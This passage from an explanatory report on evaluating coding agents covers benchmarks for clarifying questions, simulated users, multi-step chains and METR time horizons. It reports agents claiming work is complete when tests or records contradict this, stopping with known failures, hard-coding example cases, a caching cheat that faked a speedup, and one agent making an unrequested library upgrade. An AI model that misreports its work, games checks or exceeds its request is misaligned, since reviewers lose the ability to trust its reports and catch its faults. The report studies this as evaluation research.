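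| What is removed | Most of the issue, leaving a vague summary | One or two pieces of information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context | Everything except a vague opening message based on the issue's title |
| Who answers | GPT-4o, with the full issue, developers' comments and the names of the files to change | A language model with the original request and the removed pieces | Llama 3.3, with the full issue and a persona |
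| What counts as success | The hidden tests pass | At least one of three attempts passes the original benchmark's checks | The hidden tests pass |

Ambig-SWE tested each model with the full issue, with only a summary of it, and with the summary plus a user it could question. In the last condition, the prompt required the model to ask questions, because most models otherwise didn't. Asking raised every model's resolve rate, by up to 74%. With a 74% increase, a model that solved 20 tasks from the summaries alone would solve about 35.

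Even when they could ask questions, no model matched its score with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of that score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Sonnet 3.5 resolved 39.6% of the tasks when it could ask, which implies about 50% or slightly more with the full issue.

These models are old, but how they asked questions is still a useful guide to what to look for in an agent. The two Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about how the software should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and learned about as much as Sonnet 4. When the simulated user told Qwen which file to change, it often searched for the file again anyway.

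The size of the gains is less certain. GPT-4o's summaries leave out more code and error messages than people usually do when they write vague issues. Memorised fixes may also affect the results. Given a summary about two-digit years in dates, Qwen reached the correct cutoff without asking, either because it knew internet standards or because it remembered the patch.

**LHAW.** Pu and colleagues remove less and choose it more carefully. A language model divides each request into pieces and rates how much the loss of each would matter (criticality) and how easily an agent could infer it (guessability):

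`priority for removal = criticality × (1 − guessability)`

Agents then attempt the shortened request several times, and the researchers discard it if the attempts show that it has become a different but complete request. For example, removing the ages from "Find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a sensible request for all users, so an agent that returns every user has read it correctly. RealSWE's shortened descriptions could cause unfair failures of this kind.

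The results below are for MCP-Atlas tasks, which require an agent to choose and call outside tools. The first figure in each pair is the result without questions, and the second is the result with them.

| Model | Full request | One piece removed | Two pieces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% → 73.7% | 38.7% → 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% → 71.1% | 43.5% → 72.6% |
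| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% → 68.4% | 40.3% → 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% → 76.3% | 35.5% → 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% → 63.2% | 38.7% → 66.1% |

The drop from 100% exaggerates the effect of the missing information. The researchers kept only tasks that the first three models had each solved at least once in three attempts, so some failures would have appeared on a rerun with nothing removed. They also filled half of the set with variants that agents always failed without the missing information. The gains from asking don't have this problem, but they are imprecise. The percentages fit 38 variants with one piece removed and 62 with two, so Opus 4.5's gain of 13.2 points is five of the 38.

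Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it. Agents often confidently assumed the wrong meaning, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. For the billing team, "fix the rounding the usual way" may therefore be riskier than a request that doesn't mention a method.

King and Flanigan ran 50 Dialogue-SWEBench tasks twice to measure what the conversation contributes. In the second run, the user sent the opening message and was then unavailable.

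| Model | User answers | User unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 44% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 38% | 26% |

These runs used a harness that King and Flanigan designed for conversation. It has the agent list the details it needs, mark the missing ones as unknown and fill them in by asking. Across all 500 tasks and four models, this harness averaged 46.9%, compared with 32.9% for the standard OpenHands harness. Both have the same tools, including one for messaging the user. A simpler version of OpenHands that prompts the agent to ask reached 44.1%. Much of the failure to ask therefore comes from the instructions, which a team can change itself.

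An agent can ask about a missing requirement and still get it wrong. On one task that an engineer could finish in under 15 minutes, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the simulated user answered two. GPT-5 never repeated its unanswered question about what to do with invalid input. It wrote code that ignored such input, but the user wanted the code to produce an error. GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions on the same task.

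### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

An agent that asks about everything would do well on a test in which every request has a gap, so a fair test also needs complete requests, where asking questions wastes the user's time. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave models a random mix of full issues and summaries, made questions optional, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged asking.

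| Model | Prompt | Asked about summaries | Asked about full issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong encouragement | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 19% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong encouragement | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong encouragement | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three prompts | 0% | 0% |

Encouragement to ask questions made Sonnet 4 better at judging when one was needed, while Sonnet 3.5 also began to ask unnecessary ones. Llama asked almost regardless of what the issue said. The test counts only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would appear not to have noticed that information was missing. This penalises searching first, which worked well in the other experiment.

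### SWE-CoWork: requirements spread across a company

In these tests, one simulated user has all the missing information, but in a company it may be spread across several people, some of them busy. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents 101 development assignments in 101 real repositories, covering 11 programming languages. Each assignment places the agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and limited knowledge. The agent has to gather the requirements, reconcile conflicting evidence and write the code. Private tests then check the result.

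In the assignments that Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours. It can consult a project board, versioned documents, chat histories and old merge requests, but on average six colleagues hold the decisive requirements. The reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of production code across 60 files, so these assignments are far larger than the tasks on Verified.

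| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

The other eight models completed at most one assignment each. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent almost no messages to colleagues and obtained less than 2% of the requirements those colleagues held.

Xuan also reports a control experiment in which Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start. Both models' test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, bringing Astra's to almost 79%, but neither model completed any more assignments. So missing information accounts for many of the failed tests, but something else still prevents the agents from finishing the remaining assignments.

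Part of the explanation is that completion requires every test to pass. If an assignment had ten independent requirements and an agent met each with a probability of 79%, it would complete only about 9% of assignments (0.79¹⁰). Astra's failures must be concentrated in certain assignments, though, because the same calculation with its original 63% gives a completion rate of 1%, and it completed 8%. The extra information must have fixed some faults in those assignments and left others. With only 101 assignments, chance could also have hidden a gain of one or two.

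The recorded runs of Opus 5.5 show where requirements got lost:

- **Asking.** On average, 93% of its first questions about items on the project board went to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases.
- **Implementing.** Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed although the agent knew the requirement.
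- **Finishing.** In 49 runs it stopped while work on the assignment was still open.
- **Reporting.** It reported 826 requirements as done, and 255 of them (31%) failed their tests.

A language model, GPT-6 Astra, classified this behaviour, and the researchers call the links between behaviour and outcome exploratory. The figure for reporting is more reliable because it is based on tests that showed which requirements had failed.

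Another benchmark, *SWE-Clar* (2026), tests separately whether an agent knows a requirement and whether it implements it. Using real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, it runs acceptance tests on the code and questions the agent about the client's requirements. The two scores tend to rise together across nine models, but on individual requirements an agent's answer and its code don't always match. As on SWE-CoWork, clarification improved the results, but not to the level reached with complete requirements.

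Some agents can work with simulated colleagues, despite these low completion rates. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on office work in 56 simulated companies, each with 15 colleagues and a full working day of tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 completed every responsibility without a prohibited action on 69.6% of the days, though 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. SWE-CoWork requires a large code change as well as coordination, and its control experiment suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the code change.

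### When the agent's report is wrong

An agent that reports its assumptions is useful only if the report is accurate. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared what coding agents demonstrated during development with what they delivered. In each of the 25 tasks, a coding agent has to build, extend or improve another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs.

When the task is to build or extend an agent, the coding agent receives a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit versions, get scores on the examples and revise its work. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on six unseen cases. These test requirements that the text states but the examples don't cover, so the coding agent has to follow the written requirement beyond what the examples show, but doesn't have to guess unstated wishes.

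The agents mostly failed to recover what the user left unsaid. Eleven of the 50 attempts to build a new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples at the end of development, and those eleven averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One had hard-coded the two examples. Some of the high example scores were lucky, so selecting for them exaggerates the gap somewhat, but luck can't explain a drop of 80 points.

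In 58% of the runs on unseen cases that the researchers traced, the delivered software failed a basic validity check, usually because it crashed or ran out of time. A language model that reviewed the source code gave almost the same marks to agents that scored zero on the unseen cases as to those that scored above zero, so reading the code would not have revealed these failures.

More examples helped only up to a point. On PDF translation, the average score rose from 0 with no examples to 34.3 with two, but did not rise further with four. With an instruction to write extra test cases and run the whole program, the score on that task rose from 39.2 to 48.9, but results varied so much between attempts that the increase could be due to chance.

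The researchers also checked the final reports against the records of the work. The records contradicted a claim in six of 42 reports on new agents and three of 19 on improved agents. All nine described the work as complete, and the records contradicted no report of partial failure. The billing team therefore has more reason to believe a report that refunds still fail than a report that all the work is done.

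None of the five models in the main comparison is a leading one in late 2026, and the tasks are unusually ambitious, so readers can infer little about routine fixes from the scores. But Opus 5.5, a much newer model, made the same kind of false claim on SWE-CoWork. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) suggest in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that this happens because agents declare a request done once their own tests pass, even if those tests miss a mistake. An agent that misreads a request will probably write tests based on the same misreading. If it then doesn't report the choice it made, the reviewer again faces the situation in the first row of the cost table.

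### How realistic are simulated users?

The simulated users in these tests are easier to deal with than most people. They know the answer because they have the original text, including the detail removed from the agent's version. Their answer stays the same however the agent approaches the task and whatever they see along the way. A real colleague may answer from memory and be wrong, or reply "whatever is easier" and later object to the result.

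King and Flanigan had people review 120 of their simulator's conversations. In 97.5%, the simulator stayed faithful to the issue, pursued the user's goal and never claimed to do something it couldn't, such as run code. The rate was 82.5% before they added a step that has the simulator check and revise its replies. These results show that the simulator follows its instructions, but not that developers would have replied the same way.

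*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people playing the user on the same 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with the same agent. The models behaved more uniformly and cooperatively than the people did. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong, and these differences can change how often the agent succeeds. Many models also rated the agent more favourably than people did.

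Other work supports this. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Naous and colleagues that trained user simulators on real conversations. Assistants scored substantially lower with these more realistic simulators. Another study found that simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups better than others, so an agent's score could be a better guide for some users than for others.

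There is less direct evidence for coding. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say their simulated user is meant to supply information rather than imitate a real user, and that it may be more cooperative than a real user would be. In SWE-CoWork, the model GPT-5.6 Terra plays all the colleagues, and Cornelißen notes that the study doesn't examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. *CoworkerBench* (2026), another simulated workplace, gives the same warning about its coworkers.

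*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) shows how much the choice of simulated user matters. It ran five models with a neutral simulated user and with its own, and four of the models had about twice as many exchanges with its own.

| Model | Neutral simulator | SWE-INTERACT's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.3% | 14.7% |
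| Kimi K2.6 | 13.3% | 14.7% |

The same three models rank ahead of the other two with either simulator, but smaller differences depend on which simulator is used. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 tie with one and are 2.6 points apart with the other. It seems reasonable to use simulated users to find large differences in how agents handle missing information, but unwise to read the resolve rates as success rates with real people.

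### Preferences that no answer key contains

All these tests check whether an agent can recover a fact that somebody already knows. This is worth measuring because an agent that never asks, or forgets the answer it received, will fail real users too. But the tests don't cover wishes the user has not formed yet, which are also part of judging intent.

Suppose someone on the billing team asks for a PDF export of credit notes. The agent produces one with the line items first and the total on the second page. When the person opens it, they realise that customers will look for the total, and they want it at the top. The agent could not have found this preference in the repository, and if it had asked about the layout, the person might have answered "the usual". If the first version had fitted on one page, the person might have been happy with the same order.

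A fixed answer key has to specify the right layout in advance. Requiring "total first" would fail an agent whose one-page version the user would have accepted, and allowing any layout would pass an agent whose version the user would have sent back. Adding detail to the key doesn't solve this, because the user's preference depends partly on the result they see, and each agent produces a different result.

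*SLR-Eval* asks agents to find flaws in design proposals for projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, then compares the agents' points with those that expert reviewers raised. It gives credit for matches and deducts marks for contradictions. It doesn't score any other points, because they may be valid criticisms that the experts didn't make. This avoids penalizing agents for reasonable ideas, but also gives them no credit for those ideas.

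*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) has requirements that grow in stages, with tests for each stage. The tests show whether an agent can handle a change without breaking earlier work. Because the stages are fixed in advance, they can't show whether the agent's own version would have prompted that change.

*SWE-Together* (2026) comes closer. It builds simulated users from recorded sessions with real developers, and the simulator steps in only when the agent's work meets conditions taken from the recording. It also measures how much correction each agent needs. But the original developer was reacting to a different agent's work, and the recording can't show what they would have thought of a design they never saw.

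An agent can draw out some preferences by showing the user a choice early. In one Dialogue-SWEBench task, the agent had to make a function accept either `None` or a set. It proposed converting other collections to sets, and the simulated user replied that they should cause an error instead. The issue already contained that answer, but a concrete proposal can also help a real person who hasn't yet thought about the question. For the PDF export, a one-page sample might be enough.

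When the billing team reviews an agent's work, the person who made the request should say whether each correction is something they already wanted or something they decided after seeing the result. If they already wanted it, the agent may have failed to search for it or ask about it. A correction they decided on later still takes time, but it isn't evidence that the agent misread the request.

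## Judging work that runs over many steps and sessions

After an agent adds PDF export for credit notes, the billing team will want it for refunds too, then in a second currency, and each change will build on the agent's code. Most benchmarks discard that code after grading it, so their scores don't show how well it would support later changes.

### Three kinds of long work

A benchmark described as "long" may contain large tasks, chains of changes or conversations.

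In a large task, the agent gets one request, works for hours and receives one grade at the end. FrontierSWE allows up to 20 hours per run. In ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild a program from its compiled executable and documentation. Both test whether an agent can organise a big job, but nobody has to extend the result.

A chain is a series of requests in a fixed order, and the agent starts each one with the code it wrote for the previous ones. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) and *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) test agents this way. *ChainSWE* (2026) links real bug fixes that touch overlapping code, and scores each fix and the full chain separately.

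In a conversation, the user sees what the agent has done and may change the goal. SWE-Together uses simulated users to test how agents handle this. A benchmark whose requirements grow in fixed stages is closer to a chain than to a conversation.

The billing team's work will include all three, but chains matter most for a system that has already lasted ten years.

### How Multi-step SWE grades a chain

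Klavis AI released Multi-step SWE in November 2026. It has 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps each, with a median of eight steps per chain and 574 steps in total. Each step is a complete engineering request with a time limit of two to four hours. In one chain, the agent writes a Lua 5.1 interpreter in Java and then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5.

Every step goes through the same procedure:

1. The agent receives a new instruction and the workspace exactly as it left it after the previous step.
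2. When the agent stops, the grader copies the workspace into a separate container and rebuilds the software from source.
3. The grader tests the new requirements and, in most chains, the earlier behaviour that should still work. The step passes only if every check succeeds.
4. The next step begins from the agent's own workspace, even if the last step failed.

An attempt solves the chain only if every step passes. If the agent fails the third step and repairs the fault during the fourth, the chain still counts as unsolved.

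Some steps deliberately change earlier behaviour. Lua 5.3, for example, introduced a separate integer type that alters some numeric results, so from that step on the tests check for the new results. An agent can't succeed just by leaving old code alone. To keep this fair, Zeng and colleagues take both the instruction and the tests from material such as a language specification or a project's release notes. The tests use only the software's external interface, so they don't depend on helper function names.

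Eighteen chains ask the agent to speed up existing libraries. A step in these chains passes only if the output is still correct and the speedup exceeds that of the reference solution. In an early version, a cheat that cached and returned stored answers made one encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. To prevent this, the grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

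### Results for nine models

Each model attempted every chain four times, at the highest reasoning effort its harness supported.

| Model | Chains solved (95% interval) | Solved at least once in four attempts | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% (11.6–25.7) | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% (9.8–26.1) | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% (5.8–15.2) | 27.5% | 40.1% |
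| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% (5.1–15.9) | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% (2.9–12.0) | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% (2.9–10.9) | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% (1.1–7.6) | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% (0.4–6.5) | 5.8% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% (0.0–4.0) | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 chains were not solved by any model. These include 16 of the 20 chains that, like the Lua one, involve building a system and upgrading it version by version.

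The ranking depends heavily on the kind of work. Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of its attempts at the speed chains, and GPT-6 Astra solved only 5.6%. On the other 51 chains, which cover new features, upgrades and migrations, the two are nearly equal, at about 7.8% and 7.4%. Opus 5.5 still leads there with about 12.8%. The billing team doesn't tune encryption libraries, so it has little reason to prefer Fable 5.1 to GPT-6 Astra based on the overall score.

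### The arithmetic of a chain

Small failure rates compound over a chain of steps, as they do when an agent has to succeed on every attempt at a task. If the steps were independent, an agent that passes each one 95% of the time would complete a ten-step chain 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). On the same assumption, a completion rate of 18.5% over ten steps implies a pass rate of about 84% per step (the tenth root of 0.185). With eight steps, the median in Multi-step SWE, the implied rate is 81%.

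But Opus 5.5 passed only 56.8% of its steps. If the steps were independent, it would complete about 1% of eight-step chains at that rate. It completed 18.5% of all chains, so its passes must be concentrated in certain attempts.

One reason is that some projects are easier than others. Suppose an agent passes 99% of steps in half of its projects and 70% in the other half, for an average of 84.5%. If each project had ten steps, it would complete 90% of the easy projects and 3% of the hard ones, or 47% overall. If it passed 84.5% of steps in every project, it would complete only 19%.

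### How one step affects the next

Within a chain, the agent also has to build on its earlier design decisions. One SlopCodeBench problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The tool first has to handle only Python, then also JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python rules throughout the program will pass the first stage but then have to rewrite much of its code, while one that keeps each language's rules separate can add rules for the new languages.

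Zeng and colleagues found that agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. This gap overstates the damage done by bad code. The figures combine all nine models and all the chains, so a strong model on an easy chain contributes many passes in a row. Most graders also retest earlier behaviour, so a single unrepaired fault can fail several steps. To isolate the effect of the agent's own code, the researchers would have to start some attempts at each step from the reference solution, which they list as future work.

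Agents sometimes pass later steps after failing an earlier one. In the last fifth of the chains, they passed 27.8% of steps on average, but only 9.0% of attempts had passed every step up to that point, so about two-thirds of these passes came from attempts that had already failed a step. The agent may have repaired the earlier fault, or the later tests may not have covered it.

The solve rate applies to an agent that works through a whole chain without review. The billing team's reviewers would send a failed change back before anyone made the next request, so the agent would usually continue from working code. The 70.2% fits that situation better, though it comes from a mix of models and chains that the team won't use.

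### Stopping too soon

Few steps failed for lack of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the nine models the median failed step left more than an hour unused. In a sample of final reports from failed steps, 52% described the step as complete and mentioned no problem. Another 26% named specific failing checks or missing features, but the agent had stopped anyway.

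Some models' reports that a step is complete are more informative than others'. When Opus 5.5 reported a step complete without naming a problem, the step failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% for all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports provided almost no information about whether a step had succeeded.

Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. Successful attempts differed from failed ones mainly in what they compared their work with. In one migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. Another attempt made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and went back to the old version of the library. For the billing system, a similar check would be to regenerate last month's invoices after every change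 and compare them with the ones the company sent.

An agent can also leave a fault unfixed because it looks like established behaviour. On another chain, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected that its software returned "not a number" where the documentation requires zero. It left this unfixed because the code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

### How code quality changes

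Tests can keep passing while the code gets harder to change. SlopCodeBench measures this with 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for 196 checkpoints in total. The instructions specify what the program should do but not how to organise it. The agent starts each new checkpoint with its earlier code but not the earlier conversation, much as it would when a user opens a new session on an existing project.

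Orlanski and colleagues calculate two measures at every checkpoint. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated:

`weight of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)`

`erosion = weight of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ weight of all functions`

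Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every branch. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 25 and five 25-line helpers, each with a complexity of 4. The large function weighs 25 × 10 = 250 and each helper weighs 4 × 5 = 20, so erosion is 250 / 350, or 71%. Splitting the large function into five smaller ones could lower erosion to zero, even if the new functions were just as hard to follow. The measure is useful for spotting a trend, but reviewers still have to read the code.

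The newest of the 15 models tested are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both older than the leading models of late 2026. The table shows four of the models next to 473 Python projects from GitHub.

| | Checkpoints passing all tests | Passing the new tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
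| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GitHub projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. The first two columns differ because of tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 met all the new requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints, but its program failed an older test at nearly half of those. Opus 4.7 failed an older test at about three in five of the checkpoints where it met all the new requirements.

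Erosion rose during 77% of attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 kept adding options to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end. Some of that increase may come from harder requests, since the researchers didn't compare the cost of making the same change at different stages.

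The comparison with GitHub projects is less convincing than the trend within each attempt. The researchers based many of the verbosity patterns on code that agents tend to write, so agents' code was likely to match more of them. Each checkpoint also adds a whole feature to a small new program, whereas most of the GitHub projects are established.

Instructions can improve the code. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of wasteful patterns to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the GitHub projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. GPT-5.5's code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, though GPT-5.4's improved with the same prompt.

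The cleaner code didn't pass more tests. GPT-5.5's share of fully correct checkpoints fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, a difference of 11 checkpoints. So the study shows that agents' code tends to deteriorate, but not that the deterioration caused their failures. Eight checkpoints may be too few for the harm to appear, since a real billing system goes through hundreds of changes. Deteriorating code is also harder for people to read and maintain, which SlopCodeBench doesn't measure because it has no human maintainers.

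Other chain benchmarks measure damage to earlier work more directly. In SWE-Chain, according to Zeng and colleagues, agents work through 155 upgrades of Python packages, and the benchmark counts the tests that pass before a step and fail after it. A team can count such tests in its own project without having to agree on what clean code is.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of long tasks is the time horizon from METR, the organisation that had maintainers review agents' patches. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. METR calculates it as follows:

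1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent has an even chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

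Horizons have grown quickly but become hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is over a year of progress even if horizons double every four months. The interval is wide because the agent solves most of METR's tasks and few of them are very long. In January, METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

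Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November, includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

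The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative method. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

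The same multiple of human time can also mean different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

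### Why a long horizon doesn't guarantee a successful project

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. The contractors whose work set the task times had no more background than the agent, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who has worked on a billing system for years might need two hours for a change that would take a newcomer 12. An agent with a 12-hour horizon could have an even chance of completing that change, but this wouldn't mean it could do 12 hours of the engineer's usual work.

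METR also scores the tasks automatically and, like the benchmarks made of single large tasks, doesn't ask anyone to build on the result. A year of small requests to the billing system isn't one long task by METR's definition, even though each request depends on the last. The horizon is therefore weak evidence of whether the code will still be easy to change after the fiftieth request.

The low solve rates on Multi-step SWE partly reflect the size of its steps, not just their number. Some of its first steps have reference solutions of more than 30,000 lines, which would take a person far longer than 12 hours to write, so the results don't contradict the long horizons.

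Data from real work suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. That 46% success rate would put the 50% horizon for that research at roughly two to four hours.

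Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80% success. He calculates that the leading models' benchmark horizon in September, 26.7 hours, is 133 times as long as the horizon based on OpenAI's internal figures. That would put the horizon on OpenAI's own work at about 12 minutes.

That ratio is too uncertain to apply to another company. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index, not measured by METR. The 80% threshold is also hard to meet on real work, because if more than a fifth of requests are impossible or lack essential information, no agent can reach it, however short the tasks are. A gap in this direction is plausible, since real requests depend on context that METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks.

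### What to record in a multi-session trial

To see how its candidates handle a chain, the billing team can give each one the same series of related requests on a separate copy of the code. It should start a new session for each request, as its members would in practice, and keep a record of four things:

| What to record | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rework | Time spent repairing code from an earlier session, leaving out changes that a new requirement made necessary | The refund request reveals that the export drops negative amounts |
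| Reversals | Decisions that a later session undoes, and whether the agent or the requester changed course | The agent moves rounding into the PDF code, then back to the invoice module |
| Forgotten instructions | Rules that the agent breaks after the team has stated them, and where the team stated them | In the first session someone says never to change old invoices, and in the fourth the agent changes them |
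| Cost of the next change | Agent fees, plus the minutes people spend on review and correction | Adding a second currency takes an hour of review |

A new session may not include the old conversation, so it matters where someone stated a forgotten rule. If the rule was only in a chat message, the team should add it to `AGENTS.md`. If the rule was already in that file, the agent ignored it. *ChainSWE* notes that tests of memory over long conversations usually check what an assistant can recall, not what it does to a codebase. A good result on such a test therefore doesn't replace this record.

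The cost of the next change depends on both the agent and the code it inherits. To separate them, the team can have each agent make the same final change to both copies. Suppose the second-currency request takes this much of the reviewers' time:

| | On the first agent's code | On the second agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| First agent makes the change | 50 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Second agent makes the change | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |

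The first agent is five or ten minutes faster on either copy. But its code adds 15 minutes to the change when the first agent makes it, and 20 when the second agent does. If the pattern holds over several more requests, the first agent is the better choice for a single change, but over a long project its code could add more time to the team's work than its speed saves.

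## Building an evaluation from your own project's work

A trial of linked requests shows how well an agent's code supports later changes, but it covers only one corner of the billing system. To compare its two candidates on the rest of the work, the team can build a local evaluation: a set of tasks from its own past requests, which both agents attempt under the same conditions. The steps are, in order:

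1. Write down the decision that the results will settle.
2. Sample recent requests by type and size.
3. Restore the code to its state before each change.
4. Give the agent the request in its original wording.
5. Remove access to the later solution.
6. Choose graders, and test them on patches of known quality.
7. Run each agent several times on every task.
8. Read the failures, and some of the passes.

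Several companies have done this on a much larger scale. Cursor has published a good deal about how it does this for CursorBench.

### How Cursor builds CursorBench

Most CursorBench tasks come from sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. Each trace provides a request and an accepted solution, much as an issue and its pull request do in SWE-bench.

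The requests are short but require larger changes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median request length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks, and a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reported "failed after 3 attempts" although the second and third attempts had succeeded. The engineer points to 35 lines of code and asks the agent to check the logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. A build tool has translated one line of the source incorrectly, so the error from the first attempt is never cleared. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes an even shorter request, an error trace followed by the word "fix".

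Short requests allow several correct solutions, so Cursor uses agentic graders, which are language models that work as agents. Jain calls their scoring reliable but gives no error rates.

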